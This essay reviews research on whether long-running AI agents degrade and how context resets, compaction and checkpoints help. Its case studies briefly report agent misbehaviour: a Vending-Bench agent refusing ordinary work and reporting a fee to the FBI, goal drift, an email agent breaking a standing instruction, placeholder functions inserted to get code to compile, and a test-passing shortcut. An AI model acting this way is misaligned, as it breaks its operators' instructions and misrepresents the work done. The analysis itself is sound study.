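METR's horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. Two tasks that take a person equally long can also fill very different amounts of an agent's context. A test for fatigue needs to measure how the hazard rate changes with the time, steps or tokens since the last reset.

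Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which can make a rising hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and its chance of failure on both kinds increases every hour. More of the hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those still running, and the overall failure rate can drop.

| Hour | Easy tasks that fail | Hard tasks that fail | All remaining tasks that fail |
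|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 550 of 2,000 (27.5%) |
| Second | 76 of 950 (8%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 376 of 1,450 (25.9%) |
| Third | 96 of 874 (11%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 236 of 1,074 (22.0%) |

The overall failure rate falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly easy ones. METR compares tasks of different lengths instead of following each task hour by hour, but mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on its curve.

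METR's tasks do vary this much. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote to his first paper.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, a curve of the kind METR uses is compatible with hazard rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon for Mythos is 0.19, so all three remain possible.

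Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent's hazard rate changes as it works. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. The two-hour task is harder if the rate rises during a task, because its second hour is riskier than its first, and easier if the rate falls.

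Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate in any model. In the older of two datasets, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. In the newer dataset, this comparison was possible for five leading models, and the results for three of them also pointed to a rising rate. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

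Even a clear rise would not necessarily mean fatigue, because the method assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as difficult for an agent, its success rate will fall in the same way even if the agent doesn't change during the run. Zhao suggests testing this by running the same task at several lengths. Until someone does, we can't tell from METR's data whether agents tire, and Ord's revised conclusion seems premature.

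### Does a longer context make a model less accurate?

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes a long task, which needs many steps, from a long context, which contains many tokens. A good test for fatigue would keep the task the same and lengthen only the context.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested whether models could find one fact in a long text when the question shared almost no words with that fact. For example, a text might include the fact that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of questions correctly with short texts but 69.7 percent when the text was 32,000 tokens long. At that length, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half as well as they had on short texts.

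A likely explanation is that a longer text has more tokens competing with the relevant ones, which are harder to pick out if they share no words with the question.

Trouble finding the relevant facts only partly explains why models do worse on long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues found that longer inputs lowered performance by between 14 and 85 percent, depending on the model and task, even when the model could retrieve all the relevant facts. Performance still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. Asking the model to repeat the relevant facts before solving the problem helped, probably because this put the facts next to the question.

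Starting a fresh context with only the relevant text should remove this kind of decline. That is easy in an experiment, where the researchers know which text they added, but the billing agent would have to work out which of Monday's 200 files still matter on Thursday.

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) applies a similar test to agents that use websites. Each agent had to use information from an earlier task in a later one, and the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two, for a total of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The four models included Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1. According to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the success rate fell from 40–50 percent to below 10 percent, even when the necessary information was still within the context window. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the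 original objective or got stuck repeating themselves.

These agents had not done the inserted work, but they performed badly as soon as they were given the long history. This suggests that an agent's fatigue, unlike a person's, can come entirely from the text it is given. Deleting the unrelated records should then remove the fatigue completely, but the researchers tried a more realistic remedy, summarising the parts relevant to the task, and it improved performance only modestly.

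Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a study in which software agents increasingly reread files, repeated failed commands and wrote redundant summaries as their conversations grew longer. These actions add more text to the context, which can make the decline worse.

### Forgetting what is still in the context

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioural state decay" for cases in which an agent has learned something but stops acting on it. For example, an agent may notice that a command fails and later try nearly the same command again. The information may have dropped out of the context, or it may still be there without affecting what the agent does.

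One proposed remedy is a second model that monitors the agent's recent steps and keeps a short list of requirements, facts and failed attempts. At fixed intervals, it updates the list and decides whether to send the agent a reminder. Adding this model raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and from 55.0 to 61.8 percent on a set of customer service tasks.

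Part of this gain could come from a better model's help, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders. But Wu and colleagues found that reminders worked better than general advice, and that they worked better when given only as needed than when given every time. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, success still rose by 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points. These smaller gains may mean that newer models forget less, although gains this small could also be partly noise.

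A reminder gives agents with this problem some of the benefit of a reset while keeping their context. The tests didn't compare a reminded agent with a fresh instance given the same list, so they don't show how much of the decline comes from the rest of the context.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's own earlier text can harm its later work even when the context is short. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and had a simulated user reveal them in pieces, one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39 percent lower than when the user gave the full instructions at the start.

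When the user sent all the pieces together in one message, the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. When the pieces came over several messages, the models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details, and keep using those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. Their best attempts were only moderately worse, but their results were far less consistent.

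This decline appeared in conversations of only two messages, so it looks more like a bad start than gradual fatigue. Gathering all the requirements into a single message and starting a fresh context with it largely removes the decline. If the billing agent was told on Tuesday that an invoice rule had an exception, a new instance given the complete rule would probably do better than the old one, which had already written code for the wrong version.

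Akshit Sinha and colleagues looked for a more gradual decline in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, a model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and later steps were no harder than the first. The researchers scored each update separately, so one wrong total did not make every later answer count as wrong.

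Models that were almost perfect at the first step still became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more likely the model was to make another. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the earlier answers were all correct, so the length of the context also had an effect.

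Models' tendency to copy their own mistakes is the clearest evidence of machine fatigue among these experiments, because the task stays the same while the chance of failure at each step rises. Making the models larger did not stop this, but models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while some much larger models without reasoning failed after a few. The effect may therefore be small in current agents, most of which reason as they work.

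A new instance would not see the old mistakes, so it should not imitate them. But it would still need the running total, and if the previous instance handed over a wrong one, the new instance would continue accurately from the wrong number.

Wanda Hou and colleagues found a similar decline within a single answer in *A quantitative study of sustained focus in large language models* (2025). They asked models to repeat a simple operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. Beyond a certain length, the share of perfect answers fell much faster than the exponential decline that a constant chance of error would produce, so the chance of error at each repetition must have risen. People also get worse at repetitive tasks, as Mackworth's radar experiments showed, but a language model can avoid the problem by handling the string in short pieces or by writing a program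 to do it.

### Drifting away from the goal

An agent *drifts* when it gradually departs from its task or instructions during a run. This can happen without any obvious mistake. The billing agent might keep writing correct code but start to put more effort into making the program fast than into preserving the old billing rules.

Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to their goals over long runs in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents traded stocks in a simulated market. Each received a goal in its opening instructions, then came under pressure to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

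Drift increased as agents became more likely to continue patterns in their context. An agent that has bought profitable stocks fifty times has fifty examples of doing so in its context, but only one statement of its original goal. This resembles the copying of mistakes in Sinha's experiment, except that the agent's earlier actions may have been correct when it took them.

Restating the goal in a fresh context should weaken the pattern, but the pattern could persist if that context includes a summary the agent wrote after it had started to drift. For example, if a summary of the billing project listed speed as the main priority, a new instance might faithfully follow the wrong goal. Copying the original instructions into each new context avoids this particular error.

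*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an email agent was instructed never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of routine internal messages, it answered a polite outside request, even though the instruction was still in its context. A single case can't show how common such failures are, but it does show why an agent's early behaviour can be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

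### Making the job longer

Wang and colleagues also built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by controlled amounts. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions needed to complete it, so an agent repeating a failed click does not make the task longer. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200 takes at least eight actions. They lengthen tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle or by combining several tasks into one.

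The study covered more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks. The agents browsed websites, used an operating system, queried databases or controlled simulated robots. The comparison across all four areas used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Success typically held up or declined slowly over the first few additions, then dropped sharply to near zero. The drop came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. For simulated robots, success declined steeply after even small additions.

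This pattern of a small decline followed by a large one suggests that the hazard rate rises as the job grows. If the rate were constant, each added subtask would lower success by less than the one before. For example, an agent with a 90 percent chance of completing each subtask would have a 90, 81 and 73 percent chance of completing one, two and three subtasks.

Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could the difficulty of the longer tasks. An agent that has to move several blocks must also avoid knocking over the ones it has already placed. Comparing the long-running agent with a fresh instance just before the last subtask would help separate these explanations, but HORIZON did not do this.

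Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories by cause. It agreed closely with a human reviewer on a sample of 40. About 72 percent of the failures were planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment, or earlier mistakes that the agent carried forward. The rest came from memory limits, false assumptions, and what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, which here means ignoring information that is still in the context, not losing old knowledge from the weights.

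Only some of these failures look like fatigue. A fresh context might help an agent that has overlooked an old instruction or keeps repeating a failed action, but it wouldn't help one that misunderstood the job at the start. Planning errors could belong to either group, because an agent may plan badly from the start or lose track of a good plan later.

Most of these controlled tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in any of them is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Newer agents complete much longer tasks, so they must fail less often per hour of human work. But they could do this by failing less throughout a run, even if a long context still degrades their performance as much as before. The percentages from the older tests are therefore poor estimates of how current agents perform, although the mechanisms behind them could still affect these agents.

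### A simulated figure for drift

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows and reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases falling between 52 and 114. Rath did not measure any deployed agents.

In the simulated workflows, teams of agents produced reports, analysed investments or checked whether companies were following regulations. Rath modelled their behaviour on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then combined 12 measures, such as consistency of answers and choice of tools, into a stability score. This score dropped below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Stable teams had a simulated success rate of 87.3 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for teams that had drifted. Clearing the context of drifting agents and sending work to more stable ones reduced drift by 63 percent.

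A simulation can show what would follow if agents deteriorated in a certain way, but its assumptions largely determine when the decline begins and how well a reset works. Rath's small *p*-values don't change this, because generating more cases can make a simulated difference statistically significant. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that a real agent is safe for 73 interactions, or that it's likely to have trouble after that. Better evidence has to come from watching real models work for long periods, as in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a vending machine business for months of simulated time.

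## What happens when agents run for days or weeks, and which resets do they need?

Running a vending machine is a long job made up of easy steps, which makes it a good test of whether an agent stays reliable over time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated machine. The models had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens but took only 5 to 10 real hours, so the months in the results are simulated.

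Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapses usually began on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, when the agent tried to fill the machine with goods that would arrive later that day. The attempt failed, and the agents treated the error as a crisis, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In the shortest Sonnet run, the model announced that the business had closed, reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to continue for almost 700 messages. In o3-mini's worst run, the model typed out the names of its tools for about 1,300 messages instead of calling them.

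Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing context could not be the whole reason the agents stopped making sales. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day this window filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even this higher figure wouldn't show that a full window causes collapse, because a model that writes little each day takes longer both to fill its window and to make a fatal mistake. The timing is more informative. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. GPT-4o mini still got worse with a window of only 10,000 tokens, and did even worse with larger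 windows.

Continuously dropping the oldest text from the context window is a kind of reset, but it did not end the collapses. Each time Sonnet wrote that the business was dead, that statement entered the context for its next message. The original error could therefore drop out of the window while Sonnet kept repeating the false conclusion. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover, after more than 800 messages, when the model identified that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine. For an agent in this state, a correct account of its situation may therefore help more than removing old text.

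### Newer models

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Andon Labs, which created the test, has since released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in that year.

In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The rivals took customers from one another, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $63,000. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 does much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

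*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 20 vending machines, one shared warehouse and a choice of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. It based customer demand on six months of sales records from real machines. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and had a notebook that survived compaction. The study ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each.

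All 15 runs finished the six simulated months with more money than they started with, so none ended in the kind of ruin seen in Vending-Bench in 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, less than the 211,000 made by a simple program that followed fixed stock-control rules and could not learn or plan.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets also grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45, a possible sign of fatigue. Shi and colleagues warn that the surroundings and the agents' stock had changed too, so the comparison can't establish a cause.

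Late in its run, between days 136 and 169, a Kimi K3 agent placed the same order for 21 products six times, although the warehouse already held more than 2,000 units of one of them. On day 163, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent made four restocking requests that the warehouse could not fill. It then corrected itself, but made the same four requests on day 168. Clearing the context might have stopped Kimi from copying its old orders, but GLM also needed a note to preserve its correction.

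### Agents with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Around 1 April, the model began claiming to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic could not fully explain either change.

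Andon Labs had seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In a later trial at a newspaper, one agent ran a kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent could have made these poor decisions in its first hour, so they are weak evidence about whether running for a long time makes an agent worse.

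An agent project can also run for weeks but include few hours of work. In the AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest began in April 2025, several agents with their own computers share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. They raised about $2,000 for charity in the first month, but they worked only about two hours a day, or roughly 8 percent of the time, far less than a person with a full-time job.

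### Eleven days on one program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much busier example from software. Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and used Claude to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory-handling errors. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, with about 64 instances of Claude working at once at its peak. For each piece of code, one instance wrote it, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.

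Sumner's log shows at least one commit, or saved change, in 207 of the 234 hours from the first commit to the last (88 percent). The hours between midnight and six in the morning made up about 24 percent of that period and had about 24 percent of the commits, so output did not dip overall at night. However, most of the night-time commits came on a single night, and commits are only a rough measure of useful work. Sumner attributes the uneven pace to a disk setting he had forgotten to change, which let one slow search command freeze the machine for minutes.

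Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, and he supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, monitoring their output and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. Early on, instances sharing a folder interfered with one another's changes. Later, some put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. He dealt with both problems by changing the instructions, and the work continued.

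The new version passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already runs on the new Bun. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports this. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, but his estimate is not neutral because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

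No single context lasted the 11 days. The work consisted of many short tasks, and the instructions, code and test results were all in files. At one point the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for the instances to divide. An instance new to the project could read the guide, take some errors and start work. Few jobs have such a complete record of what remains to be done, and switching instances would be harder when the work is a strategy or a proof.

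### Ten days on one experiment

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce, a software company, describe a more open-ended job in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. They asked an agent to reproduce a published finding that trial-and-error training collapses if it uses attempts made by too old a version of the model, unless a mathematical correction accounts for the age of those attempts.

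The campaign lasted ten days, and the agent's clock ran on eight of them. A person attended once a day. The clock woke the main instance, or "driver", 211 times, about once every 55 minutes. Each time, the driver read its files, applied any rules it had set in advance, decided what to do, handed out work, and saved the new state. A check in the harness stopped it from ending the session before saving it.

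The driver delegated most of the detailed work to 438 worker sessions, all but 35 of them on the routine tier, and could read no more than 40 lines of any log. If a reviewer rejected a piece of work twice, a stronger model took over, and some questions went to the person. There were 25 such escalations, and 9 decisions that only the person could make. The answers went into a file of standing decisions so that the driver did not have to ask again.

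This arrangement helped with one of the harder parts of the job, training the larger model on a single machine. After three worker sessions, each training step still took 958 seconds. The driver then wrote six possible explanations and sent a worker new directions every half hour. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds. Separate reviewers also caught mistakes the driver had missed, including a way for a model to pass a test without solving the task. Their 30 reviews produced seven critical findings.

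Some lessons lasted for the rest of the campaign. One worker stopped watching a training job before it finished, which could leave an expensive machine idle until the next wake-up. The driver added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the mistake happened again. After the harness began preventing workers from stopping while their jobs were running, the mistake did not recur.

The agent reproduced the result with models of two sizes after about 40 experiments and 2,215 hours of graphics processor time. By then, the driver's context had been reset 47 times. Nijkamp and colleagues credit the harness rather than the model for the agent's ability to carry on after each reset. This fits a survey of agent research by Chen and colleagues, who report that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness.

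Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, not a benchmark. It shows that an agent can carry a research project through dozens of resets with little human attention, but not how often such projects succeed or how the agent would have done with fewer resets. The agent was also repeating published work, so it knew which result to look for, and its success was easier to check than a new discovery would be.

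### What each reset loses

Compaction is the most common reset. When the billing agent's context is almost full, the harness has a model summarise everything so far and replaces the original text in the context with the summary. The agent then continues without whatever the summary left out.

Instructions about what not to do are easy to lose this way. On Monday the customer might have told the agent never to email clients. If the agent has had no reason to email anyone since, its work won't reflect the instruction, and a summary of that work may omit it. Nothing alerts the agent to the omission. Nijkamp and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers on this problem: Shiyang Chen's *Governance Decay*, about compaction erasing safety constraints, and *Context Compaction Theory*, a theoretical treatment by Tirmazi and others.

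The risk of losing an instruction compounds when each summary is based on the previous one. If each compaction has a 99 percent chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has a 62 percent chance of surviving 47 compactions (0.99^47). At 95 percent per compaction, the chance is 9 percent. An agent can avoid this compounding by keeping the original instruction in a separate file and reading it after every reset.

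A *fresh session* does this for the whole job. The old instance writes a short state file and ends, and a new one starts with only that file in its context. In the Salesforce campaign, the driver read its latest saved state first, then the person's standing decisions, the plan, the open questions and the notes on current experiments. A separate journal recorded events in order and took priority over the saved state if it was newer.

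The new instance has fewer old mistakes to imitate, but it can't see any reasoning that the old one didn't write down. If a state file lists only the current plan, it may omit approaches that failed, and the new instance may try them again. Wu and colleagues' reminder system guards against this by recording attempts and outcomes separately from stable facts. Salesforce requires a source for every number, which should help the new instance catch a wrong figure in the file.

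*Rotation* starts fresh sessions on a schedule, before the context is full. The Salesforce harness did this every few wake-ups, partly because short contexts cost less to process. A planned switch can happen between tasks, when there is little unfinished reasoning to lose. But with more frequent switches, the agent has to read state files more often, and there are more chances to leave something out.

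Sometimes the agent gets no chance to write anything because its process crashes or stops responding. A *watchdog*, a simple program that checks whether the agent is still running, then restarts it from the last saved state. The agent loses its record of everything it did after that save, but the effects of those actions may remain. If the billing agent sent an invoice just before the crash, it might send the invoice again. Restarting also can't fix a fault in the saved state, so the Salesforce watchdog stopped restarting the agent after repeated attempts instead of repeating the same failure all night.

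### Ordinary programs need restarts too

Programs with no AI in them can also get worse as they run. In the last version of Bun written in Zig, each call to one function failed to free about 3 megabytes of memory. A test program used 1.9 gigabytes after 500 calls and 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000. In the Rust version, memory use levelled off at about 0.6 gigabytes. A program that keeps accumulating memory slows down or crashes when the machine runs out, and restarting it frees the memory.

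Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. Under the definitions used here it is fatigue, because a restart reverses it. In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Yennun Huang and colleagues proposed stopping a long-running program at a convenient time and restarting it in a clean state before it fails. This helps only if the program's hazard rate rises as it runs, because if the rate is constant, a restart takes time without making failure less likely.

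In the best-known case, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

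The Patriot missile system's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the computer cut the number off after 23 binary places, which made it too small by one part in 2^20, or about a million. Each tenth of a second came out short by 0.1/2^20 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the total error was 3,600,000 × 0.1/2^20 = 0.3433 seconds.

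After detecting a missile, the radar calculated which area to search for it next. The GAO reported how far that area shifted from its proper centre.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area altogether.

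The rounding error alone would have done almost no harm. The computer used only the difference between the times of two radar pulses, so nearly equal errors in both would have cancelled. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion during the war but had not used it everywhere it was needed. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the accumulated error no longer cancelled.

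Switching the Patriot off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Doing this every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day. But its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, and the Army assumed nobody ran it for much longer. Four days before the attack, Army officials warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

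### Rest, or a change of shift?

The Patriot needed rest, in the sense of a reset that restored its performance, but very little of it. Whether an agent's resets are also a form of rest depends on why it needs them. Agents may get worse as their context grows and recover when it is cleared, or the context window may simply be too small for the job, so that one instance has to hand over to the next, as doctors do at the end of a shift.

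If resets are only handovers, an agent with enough room in its context window should do at least as well without them. If resets work as rest, an agent with the same information should do better after one, even when its window is far from full. Controlled tests of long contexts support the rest explanation, as does GPT-4o mini's worse performance with larger windows in Vending-Bench. There is much less evidence for current agents, because nobody has run something like the Salesforce campaign without resets.

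Both explanations can be true of the same reset. A fresh session might gain accuracy from a clean context but lose some of that gain because the state file is incomplete. The right number of resets would then depend on the job. The Bun instances could start fresh for each task because they could get nearly everything they needed from the code and the compiler. A mathematician's assistant might do better to keep a cluttered context than to lose a half-formed idea.

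Resets differ from sleep in how long they take and what they restore. The Salesforce driver had a reset about every four hours. Nijkamp and colleagues don't report how long each one took, but even at five minutes each, all 47 would have taken under four hours, or about 2 percent of the eight days. A person sleeping eight hours a night would have spent a third of that period asleep. A reset also returns the model to exactly the same weights however hard it has been working, whereas one good night's sleep doesn't fully restore a person after a week of short nights.

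Sleep, however, leaves a person with most of what they learned the day before, and may strengthen some of it. An ordinary reset deletes the instance's experience except for what someone has saved, and strengthens none of what remains. Even a separate process such as dreaming, which reorganises an agent's notes, can use only the saved records. A reset therefore sets an agent back mainly through lost information rather than lost time. The billing agent could be back at work within minutes on Thursday morning and still spend the rest of the day repeating a mistake that Wednesday's instance had already corrected.

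## How often do the hardware and the service fail?

A single AI chip rarely fails, but a job that needs 100,000 of them to work at once may stop every half hour. Training a large model is such a job, because the chips work in step and one fault can halt them all. The billing agent needs only enough chips to run one copy of a model.

### From one chip to 100,000

Meta has published some of the most detailed figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the company's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculating in AI. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta also stopped it 47 times for planned work such as firmware upgrades.

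If all 16,384 GPUs ran for the whole period, they worked for 884,736 GPU-days, or about 2,100 GPU-days (5.8 years) for each of the 419 interruptions. At this rate, an eight-GPU server, the kind Meta used, would have an interruption every 264 days, and a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes. The interruptions include software bugs and network faults, so 5.8 years is not the life expectancy of a chip.

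This scaling assumes that failures are independent and that each GPU has the same constant failure rate, *k*. The chance that *N* GPUs all run for a time *t* without a failure is then e^(−*Nkt*). The *mean time between failures*, counting only running time, falls from 1/*k* for one GPU to 1/(*Nk*) for *N* GPUs.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, used 11 months of records from two of Meta's research clusters to check whether failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. Jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, so jobs on 1,024 GPUs should have run 1/128 as long, or 8.9 hours. They ran for 7.9 hours. The prediction also held reasonably well for jobs on about 4,000 GPUs.

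Failure rates differ between systems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failure events in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs in 63 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table scales each rate to 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server.

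| System | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

Definitions of failure vary, and Lablup's count includes machines that merely slowed down, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures are still close enough that "every 20 to 50 minutes" is a fair summary.

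The last row gives 50 minutes between failures, but Salpekar and colleagues say a job on 100,000 GPUs has one every 18 minutes. They don't state how many GPUs each server holds. Their failure rate would give 18 minutes if each server held about three, but Meta's Llama 3 servers, which used the same type of GPU, held eight. Larger jobs may have extra kinds of failure, or the 18-minute figure may come from other data. The larger research cluster's failure rate also gives 18 minutes, though neither paper connects the two.

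Their figures for useful time fit a rate of one failure every 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs better than one every 18 minutes. The 32,000-GPU job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. At the slower rate, it would fail about every two and a half hours and lose five to eight minutes each time. At the faster rate, it would have to recover in less than three minutes, which seems too fast because the first training step after a restart can alone take several minutes.

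### Saving progress

A training job regularly saves its state as a *checkpoint*, so if it stops, it can resume from there instead of starting over. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model this way on 480 GPUs in 60 servers. The developers had hardware problems almost every week. Each time, they swapped the broken server for one of four spares and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

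Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose a save pauses the job for a time *s*, the job saves at intervals of *T*, and failures come on average every *M*. Saving takes up a share *s*/*T* of the time. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work, which is a share *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is

*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

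The total loss is smallest when −*s*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so the best interval is *T* = √(2*sM*). This is the Young–Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined. At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2*s*/*M*).

Suppose each save takes 30 seconds. With a failure every 186 minutes, as in Llama 3 training, the job should save about every 14 minutes and would lose about 7 percent of its time. With a failure every 30 minutes, it should save every five and a half minutes and would lose 18 percent. Restarting adds to both losses.

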